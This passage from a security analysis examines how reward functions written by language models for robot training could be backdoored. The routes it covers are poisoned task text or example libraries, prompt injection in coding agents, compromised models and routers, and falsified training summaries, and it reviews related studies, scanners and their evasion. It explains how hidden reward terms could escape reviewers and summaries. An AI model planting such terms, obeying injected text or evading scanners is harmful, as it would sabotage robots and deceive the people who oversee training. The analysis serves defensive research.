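An attacker who controls only the reward code has to fix the rule before training starts. The code can record what has happened so far in an episode, but it can't subtract later rewards, as SleeperNets does, because they haven't arrived yet. The attacker could write in a guess at those rewards, but the right figure changes as the policy improves. The attacker also can't add an artificial pattern to the robot's camera image, so the trigger has to be a state that the simulator already produces and that the code can recognise from the variables it receives. Once the robot is in use, the attacker must wait for that state to occur or arrange it physically, whereas Zhang and colleagues wrote the trigger into the observations.

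In return, this attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The users run the reward code themselves, and the planted rule applies every time the trigger state comes up. (Python code could also try to tamper with other parts of the training program, but that would be ordinary malware and not a reward term.)

Of these experiments, the fixed-penalty test on CartPole seems closest to the last row of the table. It used a fixed rule and a state the cart can reach by itself, and it planted the backdoor almost perfectly. The lava test also required control over how often the trigger appeared. Both are toy problems, so there is still little evidence that a fixed rule can plant a backdoor in a realistic robot task.

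## Can poisoned instructions or retrieved examples put a hidden term into the code?

A language model writes reward code from text that other people have written. Someone who can change that text may be able to influence the code without touching the model, the training machine or the reward function. The relevant experiments used coding agents, code generators and robot planners, and researchers measured how often a model copied or followed planted text.

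### What the model reads

Ma and colleagues took the official wording of Eureka's task descriptions from the environment's repository where they could, so the description and the source code often came from the same outside source. Trimming the source code removes most of the places to hide a message, but it leaves the comments in the remaining code. The model receives the environment code in each of the five rounds, so a poisoned comment would have five chances to work.

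In Text2Reward, the task can come from a user or from another language model that has split a long job into steps. The model that writes the reward also reads an expert's description of the environment and notes on helper functions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* adds a stage in which one model reads a description of the system and lists its states and actions. A second model then writes the reward code from that list, the description and the objective. A false statement in the description can therefore reach the second model both directly and through the list.

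A coding agent that runs the loop, as in RoboCoach, can also read other files in the repository, and web pages if it has internet access. Many coding agents read rule files, which contain a project's standing guidelines for writing code.

| Text | Usual source | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | A user, a benchmark's repository or a planning model | The user, a contributor to the repository, or anyone who controls the system that passes tasks along |
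| Environment code and comments | A simulator or benchmark | Its maintainers and contributors, or someone using a stolen account |
| Environment summary and helper notes | An expert or another model | Anyone who can edit those files or the material behind them |
| Retrieved example | The example library | Anyone who can add an entry, and the loop itself if it saves its own code |
| Previous candidate and training summary | The loop | Anyone who tampered with an earlier round or with the training logs |
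| Repository files, rule files and web pages | Whatever a coding agent opens | Their authors, and anyone who can edit them |

An attacker could also use this material to give the model false information, such as a comment that mislabels a joint. But this would probably corrupt the reward in every state and lower the fitness score.

### Obeying and imitating

Planted text can affect reward code in two ways. The model may follow a hidden instruction (prompt injection), or it may imitate a poisoned example that contains no instruction.

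A poisoned instruction is flexible because it can describe the unwanted behaviour in words and leave the model to find the right variables in each task. But an instruction looks out of place in a code comment, so a person or filter reading the prompt has a fair chance of spotting it. A poisoned example is much less conspicuous because it is reward code where reward code is expected. The attacker's difficulty is that the model has to keep the planted part while rewriting the rest for a new task.

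Eureka uses no worked examples, so in its first round the main danger is a poisoned instruction in the task text or the environment code. From the second round on, the model also receives the best earlier candidate and may keep any hidden term in it. Text2Reward has a library of worked examples, so either a poisoned instruction or a poisoned example could put a hidden term into its code from the start.

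### Text2Reward's growing library

The library provides examples for the model to imitate. On two cube tasks, Xie and colleagues found that code written with an example used conditional statements to separate the stages of approaching, grasping and lifting, while code written without one mostly added the stage rewards together. They concluded that GPT-4 had taken the staged format from the example and applied it to new tasks.

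Text2Reward searches the library by instruction alone, so an attacker can pair an ordinary instruction with almost any code. If the poisoned entry ranked first, it would be the only example in the prompt.

Xie and colleagues call the stored code verified, but the only automatic check they describe is whether it runs. The videos shown to users could easily fail to reveal a term that matters only in rare states. If a reward function with a hidden term entered the library, the system would later show it to the model as a good answer to a similar task. The model might copy the term into a new function, and because generated code can be added to the library, that function could be stored too, so the term could spread after a single action by the attacker.

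Nobody has tested this in Text2Reward. *MLREF* (2026), a newer method that reuses modules of reward code, may have a similar weakness, since a hidden term in a module would be carried into each new task that uses it. Some of MLREF's prompts also tell the model to return a single data object with no reasoning or extra text, so a reviewer has no explanation to check against the code.

### EVOMAL

The closest experiment to a self-filling reward library is *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which studied coding agents that write small software tools, save them in a library, and search the library when they need a new tool. For each task, the agent received the source code of the five stored tools whose descriptions best matched the task. It could read these tools but not call them, so planted code could spread only if the agent wrote it into a new tool.

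The researchers added eight malicious tools to a library of 232 harmless ones. Each malicious tool contained a useful helper function and a payload. By default, the payload was code that sends out passwords and keys, which the researchers tested with fake ones in a sealed environment. A wrapper around the payload encouraged agents to copy the whole block. The wrapper combined written instructions with ordinary code structure, so the main results do not separate obeying the instructions from imitating the code.

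The test used 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, chosen because they called for programming tools. All six models wrote the malicious code into new tools, in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. At the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as the attacker had planted. Nearly every copy ran and contacted the researchers' test server.

The rate is the product of how often the agent saw a planted tool and how often it copied one that it saw. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that copied most, this gives

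$$0.784 \times 0.533 = 0.418$$

The first factor depends only on the search, so it was the same for every model. The copying rate ranged from 25.9% to 53.3% across models and did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

When the researchers removed the wrapper and left only the payload, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied it in 11.1% of tasks. In a control library with no malicious code, the same model copied harmless helper code in 13.7% of tasks, so it may copy some of what it reads whether or not it is malicious. The 11.1% rate is the better guide to how often a hidden reward term would be copied if it came with no inducement. With a version of the wrapper that contained no commands, the rate was 28.8%, which suggests that code structure alone can encourage substantial copying.

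The attack's success depended heavily on how well the planted tools suited the task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code in 84% of tasks from pytest, a testing project, but in 16% of those from Django, a web framework, and in none from SymPy, a mathematics package. When the researchers rewrote only the tools' names and descriptions to suit one family of tasks, the highest rate rose to 86.7%, for Qwen3-Coder-Next on 15 testing tasks. Even a single planted tool gave a rate of 19.6%.

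### Whether planted code keeps spreading

Wu and colleagues also removed the planted tools and ran the agents for five more rounds. In each round, newly written tools replaced half the library. Qwen3-Coder-Next reached 68% by the fifth round, entirely from copies it wrote itself. Three of the six models kept spreading the code, while the rates for the other three fell.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was among those that fell back, even though it copied most readily. Its tools were so specific to their original tasks that the search stopped returning them. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general tools that kept turning up for unrelated tasks. To describe this, Wu and colleagues borrow a model from the study of epidemics, in which each tainted entry leads on average to

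$$\rho = c\,q\,\phi$$

new ones in the next round. Here $c$ is the chance that the model copies planted code it has seen, $q$ is the number of times the search returns the entry in a round, and $\phi$ is the share of new entries that stay in the library. If $\rho$ is above 1 the code can keep spreading, and if it is below 1 the code dies out. The model's estimate was wrong for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for which it predicted continued spread. Wu and colleagues think that the copies crowded one another out of the search results.

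For a reward library, the number of examples retrieved at once matters too. Suppose a share $f$ of the entries is tainted, the search picks $k$ entries at random, and the model copies planted code with probability $c$ whenever it sees some. The chance that a new entry is tainted is then

$$c\,\big[1-(1-f)^k\big]$$

With $k=1$, as in Text2Reward, this is $cf$, which is less than $f$, so the tainted share shrinks as the library grows. With $k=5$ and a small $f$, it is about $5cf$, which is more than $f$ whenever $c$ is above 0.2. All six models in EVOMAL had copy rates above 0.2.

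Retrieving one example at a time therefore gives Text2Reward some protection, although newer models accept longer prompts, which can hold more examples. Real searches also aren't random. EVOMAL's agents saw a planted tool in 78.4% of tasks, compared with about 16% if the tools had been picked at random. A tainted reward function whose instruction resembles many others could therefore still spread at $k=1$.

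### Defences in EVOMAL

Existing detectors did poorly. A list of forbidden names caught none of 275 infected tools, because the agents gave their tools new names. A code scanner caught 85%, but it relied on recognising one way of sending data over the network. Its detection rate fell to 7% when the researchers replaced that code with an equivalent.

Adding a short warning to the agent's standing instructions worked much better. It warned the agent about the kind of wrapper used in the attack and told it to write only code that the task needed. The rate fell to at most 1.8% in the main tests and 6.7% (one task out of 15) in the worst case, and no model completed significantly fewer tasks. Two vaguer warnings left the rate at about 30%. Wu and colleagues also propose keeping new tools out of the searchable library until a curator has signed them, which would stop the spread but not the first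 infection.

It's unclear how much the instruction would help with reward code. A tool for running tests has no need to send out passwords, but a reward function for lifting a cube might well need a bonus for a particular gripper position. The model would have to judge whether an unfamiliar term helps training, and experts often can't tell that by reading the code.

### Poisoned examples for code generators

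Two studies of retrieval in ordinary code generation help isolate imitation. In both, the system retrieves examples from a large collection of code, and the attacker adds examples with security flaws to that collection. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 12,053 functions and gave the model one example per request. The table shows the share of generated code that was vulnerable before and after the attacker added one flawed example chosen to match the request.

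| Model | Embedding search, clean | Embedding search, poisoned | Keyword search, clean | Keyword search, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama-3 | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| CodeLlama | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

The attack did more damage with embedding search, the kind Text2Reward uses, because that search returned flawed code for 38% of requests, compared with 5% for keyword search. Lin and colleagues chose the flawed examples with a different embedding model, so the attacker didn't need a copy of the victim's search system.

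Poisoning was much less efficient when the attacker could not predict the requests. Adding flawed examples equal to 20% of the collection raised CodeLlama's rate of vulnerable code only to 36%. Attacking a reward library would be easier if the tasks came from a public benchmark, because the attacker could predict them. The generated code stayed about as similar to the correct answers as before, so a check on general code quality would have missed the change. A language model judged whether code was vulnerable, with 77% to 81% accuracy in manual checks, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

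In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) took working code for each of 85 programming tasks, added a chosen security flaw, and wrote comments that falsely described the code as safe. Every flawed example was among the three shown to the model for its task. The generated code contained the chosen flaw in 80% to 93% of cases, depending on the model.

In a further test with CodeLlama, Gadey and colleagues removed the false comments, and 77 of the 85 outputs still had the flaw, compared with 79 before. With clean examples, 25 outputs had it. A working example with a flaw in it was enough, with no instruction and hardly any deception. A defence that added security advice to the prompt reduced the attack's success rate to between 40% and 71%. That advice draws on known types of software flaw, and reward functions have no comparable catalogue.

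CodeLlama copied the flaw in about 90% of cases when there were no misleading comments, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied EVOMAL's bare payload in 11.1%. The models and tasks differ, but the kind of tampering probably matters too. The flawed examples that Gadey and colleagues print either lack a safeguard or use an unsafe operation in place of a safe one. The model can reproduce the flaw just by following the example and leaving the safeguard out. EVOMAL's payload was extra code, unrelated to the task, that the agent had to add.

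A hidden bonus is also an addition, so the lower figure seems more relevant. But an attacker could get the same effect by leaving something out. In the bin case, suppose the honest reward included a 6-point penalty for dragging a wedged part. An example that left out the penalty in that state would change the robot's choice as much as a 6-point bonus. Text2Reward's door-opening code shows that a model working from an example can leave something out by accident, although that omission spoiled the task and was easy to notice.

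### Injected instructions in coding assistants

Coding assistants often follow instructions in files they treat as guidance. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested the code editor Cursor with 314 attacks hidden in rule files. The attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases across five kinds of project. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a follow-up article, gives a wider range of 41% to 84%. These attacks tried to make the assistant run commands, which is more conspicuous than adding one term to a reward function. But rule files are supposed to contain instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about comments in environment code.

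A coding agent can also run an attacker's code without following an instruction or copying an example. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put malicious scripts into 20 real software repositories and gave OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.4, ordinary jobs in them. Over 1,920 runs, the scripts stole a planted secret in 45.5% of runs when the job was to run the tests, 24.9% when setting up the project, 14.8% when adding a feature, and 8.6% when fixing a bug. Running the tests was also the most dangerous job in smaller comparisons with other agents and models.

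Zhu and colleagues found that security rules made the agent warn of attacks more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the script had run. An agent running a reward-writing loop spends much of its time starting other people's simulators and training scripts, which is more like running tests than fixing bugs. A malicious script that runs with the agent's permissions might be able to edit the reward file directly, and adding a hidden term would be only one of many things the attacker could do.

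### Injected instructions in robot planners

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, compared the places where an attacker might put an instruction. They used a simulated kitchen in which GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, planned a robot's actions. Some attacks changed the task description, and others added text to the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice in the room.

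A plain instruction to break two objects achieved half of the attacker's goal on average when it was in the task description, but only a fifth when it was among the observations. The model seems to have given more weight to the part of its prompt that normally contains instructions. More persuasive wording removed most of the difference. These results suggest that planted text is more dangerous to a reward writer in the task description than in a comment in the environment code.

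Longer goals were harder to plant. With three kinds of persuasive wording, attacks through the observations achieved 63% of a two-step goal on average but only 15% of a goal with four dependent steps. For attacks through the task description, the figure fell less, from 57% to 45%, probably because the planner included the extra steps in its plan. The language model has to write a hidden reward term only once, and the policy then learns the behaviour without a chain of further decisions from the model.

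In 10 of 80 single-robot runs, the robot completed both its assigned task and the attacker's goal. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that a monitor that checks only whether the task is finished would miss these cases. An attacker who hides a term in the reward code wants the same result. But most of the attacks disrupted the task, which would lower the fitness score in a reward-writing loop. Each condition had only five runs.

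### What carries over to reward code

For an attacker, a planted reward term has some advantages over the malicious code in these experiments. EVOMAL's scanner could look for a network call, whereas a bonus is ordinary arithmetic on variables that the reward function already uses. A loop that draws many candidates also gives the attacker many attempts. If each of Eureka's 16 first drafts had an independent 11% chance of including the term, at least one would include it about 85% of the time. But Eureka keeps only the best draft, and if the term doesn't affect the score, that draft would include it just 11% of the time.

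The term also has to work in the new task. According to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, many attempts to misuse robots through their language models fail because the resulting programs contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. A bonus that depends on a cube's position would crash a reward function for a walking robot. Copying between two cube tasks is more plausible, because tasks that share a simulator and a robot have more variables in common and the search tends to pick similar tasks.

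The loops' repair steps might help the attacker. Like Text2Reward, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* asks the model to fix code that doesn't run, and it also checks the shape and type of the output. When a copied term refers to a missing variable, the model could delete the term or keep it by switching to a variable that works. No experiment shows which is more common.

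Even a term that runs may have the wrong size, because the model may copy point values unchanged, as Text2Reward's model did between two cube tasks. The workable range can be narrow, as the bin example showed, so a bonus that suited the task in the library could easily be too small or too large for the next one. An attacker could instruct the model to choose a suitable size, but the model would have to guess, because it writes the code before any policy has trained on it.

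EVOMAL's payload also took effect as soon as the agent ran its new tool, whereas a copied bonus works only if a policy learns from it in training. The rates at which coding agents copy planted code are therefore closer to an upper limit on how often a similar planted example would produce a backdoored robot.

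## Can a compromised language model write the hidden term unprompted?

Planted instructions and examples work only while they are in the prompt, where someone might notice them. A language model that an attacker has compromised could add a hidden term even when the prompt contains nothing suspicious. Researchers have demonstrated attacks like this on models that write ordinary code and on models that control robots, but not on models that write rewards.

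### Routes for compromising a model

An attacker can poison pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge amount of text from the public web, just by publishing pages that the developer will collect, but has no control over later training. An attacker can also poison fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which a developer trains the model further on chosen examples. This requires access to the data set, perhaps as a contractor who writes examples or as the owner of a public code repository. According to *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), outsiders usually can't reach the training data and systems of large models, so such backdoors are hard to plant in practice.

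It is easier to tamper with a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The attacker can also offer an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job. In both cases the attacker controls all of the extra training and only has to persuade people to use the result. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that users often install them after at most a quick check.

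An attacker can also change a model's replies on their way to the user, without altering the model. Many people reach commercial models through a router, a third-party service that forwards requests to several providers. The router has to decrypt each message to forward it, so it can also rewrite the message. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied 28 paid and 400 free routers. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the models' commands, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

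### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

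The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, but 100 were not. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

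Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

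None of these behaviours involved writing code, and writing a hidden reward term is much more complicated than producing gibberish. The paper leaves open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 still suggests that a huge training set offers little protection by itself, but it is not an estimate for reward code.

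### Backdoored code models

Attacks on code-writing models are closer to the reward case. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2021, Schuster and others poisoned code-completion models so that they suggested insecure code. By 2024, an attack called CodeBreaker could hide such flaws from common code scanners and GPT-4.

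Yan and colleagues recreated four of these attacks on newer models by poisoning 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data. In one test, the safe way to build a web page was a function with built-in protection against malicious input, but the poisoned model used a lower-level function that skipped it. Both versions are valid code and look appropriate, so the difference is easy to miss.

Some of the attacks needed no trigger word, because the model wrote the flaw whenever the surrounding code called for that kind of function. A compromised reward writer could likewise add a hidden term whenever anyone asked it for a reward function. The term would then reach every user of the model, but many more people would have a chance to notice it.

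Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) cites work in which poisoned code models kept their backdoors after users had done this.

### Tampered adapters in robot control

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, tested tampered adapters on a system that drives a robot. The user typed an instruction, a language model turned it into a structured command giving speed, turning rate and duration, and control software passed the command to the robot. The attacker supplied the adapter but could not change the prompts or the software. The adapter's training data contained about 500 normal examples and 300 poisoned ones. In each poisoned example, the instruction called the robot by a particular everyday name, and the answer was a command to turn left, whatever the user had asked for.

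The researchers placed the backdoor at two stages. One adapter learned to write the wrong action in plain language before writing the command. The trigger changed that sentence, but when the software then prompted the model for the final command, the model generally followed the user's request and the robot acted correctly. The other adapter learned to write the wrong command directly, in the format the software required. This attack succeeded for 83% of triggered prompts on average across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without the trigger, the robot acted correctly more than 93% of the time. The tests covered a simulation and a small wheeled robot.

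In a reward-writing loop, the learning algorithm receives the number the reward function returns but never the model's reasoning, so a backdoor that corrupted only the reasoning would have no effect on the policy. The backdoor has to put a working term into the code, where a reviewer can at least see it, though the model's reasoning can still look innocent.

The result may not carry over completely to Eureka, because the robot software generated the plain-language action and the command in separate steps. Eureka's model writes its analysis and code in a single reply, so a corrupted analysis might influence the code more often.

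Xie and Wei-Kocsis also had a second language model compare each command with the user's instruction. This cut the attack's success rate to about 20% but raised the response time from under a second to 8 or 9 seconds. Such a delay could be dangerous in a moving robot, but it would hardly matter in a loop that trains policies for hours. The comparison would be harder in such a loop, though, because a small bonus for an unusual gripper position may not contradict the task description the way a left turn contradicts an instruction to go forward.

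### The model's trigger and the policy's trigger state

An attack on a reward-writing loop that uses a compromised model can involve two triggers. The model's trigger is something in the prompt that causes it to write the hidden term. The trigger state is the situation in which the term adds reward and the trained policy later misbehaves. In the bin-picking example, a compromised model might add the bonus only when the prompt names a certain robot arm. The arm's name would be the model's trigger, and the wedged part would be the trigger state.

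| | Model's trigger | Trigger state |
|---|---|---|
| Where it occurs | In the prompt | In the robot's body or surroundings |
| When it matters | While the model writes reward code | During training and when the robot is in use |
| What it causes | The model adds the hidden term | The term pays, and the policy misbehaves |
| How often it must occur | Possibly once | Often enough in training for the policy to learn |
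| How to test for it | Change the prompt | Start the simulation in unusual states |

An attack on a language model that controls a robot directly needs only one trigger. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) studied a service provider that hides a rule in the model's standing instructions. The rule stopped the robot after a particular sequence of three of its own movements, which the researchers inserted into its recorded history. The attack worked on three simulated four-legged robots and three open models in every trial except one, in which the robot had already left the room. A provider could also hide a rule in a reward writer's instructions, but the language model is no longer involved once the policy is trained, so the rule would have to make the model write the trigger state into the code.

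A task name, a robot type or a variable name could each serve as the model's trigger, and Eureka's prompt usually contains all three. Attackers have used variable and function names as triggers in code-search models, according to *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*. The attacks tested in *LoRA-Patch* (2026) include one triggered by a topic, one by a plausible phrase, and one that needs three triggers at once. An attacker with a single target might prefer a combination, such as one robot, one task and one variable, because other users would rarely set it off by accident. A trigger that used the name of a popular benchmark robot would affect more victims but would also come up in many researchers' tests.

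A router can act on conditions beyond the words in a prompt. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes two routers from the study by Liu and colleagues. One waited for 50 requests before doing anything malicious. The other acted only when a coding agent was running autonomously on projects written in Rust or Go. Both would probably have passed a short test with a few sample prompts.

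The evidence conflicts on how precise a model's trigger can be. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments of a trigger often activate a backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also activate a backdoor. But the models that Souly and colleagues trained mostly behaved normally when given a similar trigger. If a robot's name were an imprecise trigger, hidden terms would also appear in code for similar robots, which would give testers more chances to find them.

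### Writing a term for an unfamiliar environment

The code backdoors that Yan and colleagues tested insert stock code that needs little change from one program to the next, such as an instruction to skip a website's security certificate check. A hidden reward term has no stock form, because its variables, trigger state and size all have to suit the environment. An attacker who poisons a model's training has to teach the model to fit the term to environments that the attacker may never have seen.

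One result suggests that the need for variety would weaken a backdoor. Yan and colleagues trained a model on three differently written versions of the same flaw, all sharing one trigger. When given 20 prompts containing the trigger, the model produced the most successful version within five attempts for 8 prompts, and each of the other two for only 2.

However, Eureka showed that a good language model can write working reward code from an environment's source code alone. Fine-tuning such a model on poisoned rewards for many different robots might teach it to adapt the hidden term as well. A compromised model also takes part in every round, unlike an example copied once from a library. From the second round on, it receives a training summary, so it could in principle enlarge a bonus that had been too small to work. None of these experiments implanted behaviour that elaborate.

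A malicious router avoids most of these difficulties. Its operator can read the environment code in the user's request, write a term to suit it, and adjust the term after reading each training summary. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of tampering on ordinary software in *Rewriting the Response Path*. Their router changed one part of a model's reply, then had the same model rewrite the surrounding explanation to match. In 69.0% of bug fixes for the web framework Django, the altered code passed the public tests but defeated a hidden security test. On a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness.

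The public tests checked only whether the program worked, much as a fitness score checks only the task.

Luo and colleagues propose that the model's provider sign the commands in each reply so that the user's computer can verify them. In their tests, this check rejected every altered reply, accepted every genuine one, and added 0.0167% to the response time. The method needs the provider's cooperation, and Crosley reports that the router study found no major provider signing its commands. If a loop takes its reward code from the ordinary text of a reply, the signature would also have to cover that text. Users can also avoid the problem by connecting to the provider directly.

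### What repeated drafts can reveal

Eureka asks for 16 drafts in each round, which gives a reviewer something to compare. If a backdoor in a reward writer worked as often as the one in the robot adapters, about 13 of the 16 drafts would contain the hidden term. The chance that all of them did would be only

$$0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$$

Most drafts would then reward a state that a few did not. This is a weak clue, because drafts from an uncompromised model also differ a great deal. A reviewer could learn more by changing the names of the task, robot and variables, drawing another 16 drafts, and checking whether a term disappears. A drop from 13 drafts to none would be very hard to explain by chance. The reviewer could also compare drafts from independent models.

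A less reliable backdoor would be harder to find this way. If it worked 15% of the time, the term would appear in two or three of the 16 drafts and would look like ordinary variation. Renaming the variables would also fail to expose a backdoor that responds to the general kind of task, since the task would stay the same.

### Scanners for backdoored models

People who download an open-weight model can scan it for backdoors before they use it. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so Microsoft's scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then looks for phrases that cause unusual internal activity and unusually predictable output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response. It raised no false alarms on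 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%.

Backdoors with varied output are harder to find, and a hidden reward term would have to vary from task to task. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models whose planted behaviour was writing insecure code. Triggers that depend on context may also escape it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's reliance on memorisation with a backdoor related to the Harry Potter books. Of 512 outputs that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. A trigger such as a general type of robot task might show up just as rarely.

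Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, a scanner for code models that needs no access to their weights. A poisoned model tends to complete the planted code once it has written the first word or symbol, even without the trigger, so CodeScan tries many possible first words on harmless prompts and looks for code structures that recur. A second language model then checks whether those structures contain a specified security flaw. In tests on 117 models, CodeScan scored about 0.98 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken detections, where 1 is perfect. When the planted flaw came in three versions, it found two.

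CodeScan would be difficult to adapt to rewards because the user has to specify the type of flaw in advance. Benign reward functions also contain many recurring structures, such as distance penalties and success bonuses, and the second model would have no definition of a malicious structure.

Scanners also raise false alarms. CodeScan wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models, or 7.41%. If 1 in 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor and CodeScan caught every one, only about 1 in 75 of its alarms would be real. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an early test in which another scanner flagged all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious.

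An attacker who knows how a scanner works can train a model to evade it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models from the weights alone, without running the models. In eight models trained with a penalty to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one of the places the method scanned. Scanning the weights also can't detect an attack that tampers only with the model's standing instructions or its replies.

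## Can false training summaries steer the next rewrite?

The training summary is the only report a language model gets on how its last reward function performed. An attacker who could falsify it might influence the next version of the code without changing the task description, the example library or the model. The attacker's influence would depend on how closely the model follows the numbers, and on whether false numbers could lead it to write something as specific as a hidden bonus.

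### How the model uses the numbers

Eureka's first summary in the Shadow Hand example contains 39 numbers, in three rows of 13. The prompt leaves out earlier summaries, so the model can't compare a suspicious figure with previous ones. Five rounds involve four rewrites, so an attacker has four summaries to falsify.

A few numbers can prompt a large change. In the humanoid example, the speed component was an exponential of the robot's forward speed. After its value passed 200 in the summary, the model's rewrite divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential. At a speed for which the old code paid 204, the new code paid

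$$204^{1/5} \approx 2.9$$

so the same running earned about a seventieth as much from that term. An earlier version of the humanoid's reward had a component that stayed at zero throughout training, and the model deleted it. Both changes were sensible responses to accurate numbers, but the model would probably have responded to false ones in the same way.

Ma and colleagues removed the component values from the training summary, leaving only the fitness scores. The average normalised score on the nine Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on tasks with more variables. For the task-by-task comparison, they averaged over independent searches to limit the effect of any one lucky search. The component values therefore help the model write better rewards. But the test removed values without falsifying any, so it doesn't measure how much false values would mislead the model.

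*MLREF* reports a bigger average loss, 53.3% on three tasks, when its language model did not write reflections on the results. The raw training feedback stayed in the prompt, so the test measured only the value of the model's analysis.

Some newer summaries contain conclusions as well as measurements. Wang and colleagues' rewriting prompt gives the success rate, the mean reward and a written list of diagnosed problems. On DoorKey-8×8, one series of rewrites raised success in short trial runs from 29% to 99%. An attacker could use a false diagnosis to name the exact term to remove, instead of hinting at it with numbers.

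### Altered numbers

A training summary can mislead the model if someone has changed its numbers, if it omits a reward term, or if it contains text that the model follows as an instruction. Introducing each of these faults requires a very different kind of access.

| Fault | What the model receives | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers | Values that training did not produce | Write access to the logs, to the program that builds the summary, or to the connection with the language model |
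| Omission | Accurate values, with one term missing | Only a way to get the term into the code |
| Injected text | Words that read as an instruction | A way to put text into a log, an error message or a user's comment |

Eureka's rules of thumb make the effect of a false number partly predictable. The model has a reason to drop a genuine safety penalty if the training summary falsely shows its values as flat, and a reason to shrink the penalty if the summary exaggerates them.

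As in the bin-picking example, removing a legitimate penalty can change the robot's choice as much as adding a malicious bonus. A reviewer would find nothing malicious in the new code, because the attacker has added nothing to it.

The attacker can't count on this. A model given a summary that shows a penalty stuck near zero might enlarge the penalty instead, which would make the robot safer. An attacker who can change the fitness scores before Eureka ranks the 16 drafts can steer the rewrite more directly by choosing which draft goes forward.

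### Terms that never reach the summary

Eureka's training summaries include a reward component only if the reward function lists it in its dictionary. The summaries Ma and colleagues print for the Shadow Hand, humanoid and pouring tasks don't include the total reward. Another Shadow Hand function lists its total as a component, so whether the total appears depends on how the model writes the function.

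If the code adds a hidden term to the total reward without listing it as a component, the summary omits that term, though every number it includes is correct. The language model can still find the term because the code is in the same prompt, but a person who reads only the summary can't. Comparing the sum of the listed components with the total reward could reveal the omission, but the two often differ even when no term is hidden.

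Labels can also mislead. In the human-written reward for the pouring task, the dictionary lists each hand's distance from its handle under a name ending in "reward", but the total subtracts those distances. Falling values therefore mean that the hand is getting closer and the policy is doing better. The misleading names were unintentional, and the model could work out the sign from the code.

An attacker has a good reason not to list a hidden term, because a bonus for a rare state would look useless in the summary. Take a 6-point bonus for a state that occurs in 1 of 1,000 episodes, with 200 steps per episode. Even if the policy collects it every time, the average per step is

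$$\frac{6 \times 0.001}{200} = 0.00003$$

Eureka prints values to two decimal places, so the row would be all zeros, and the rules of thumb would make the model more likely to rewrite or discard the term. An unlisted bonus avoids this because it has no row.

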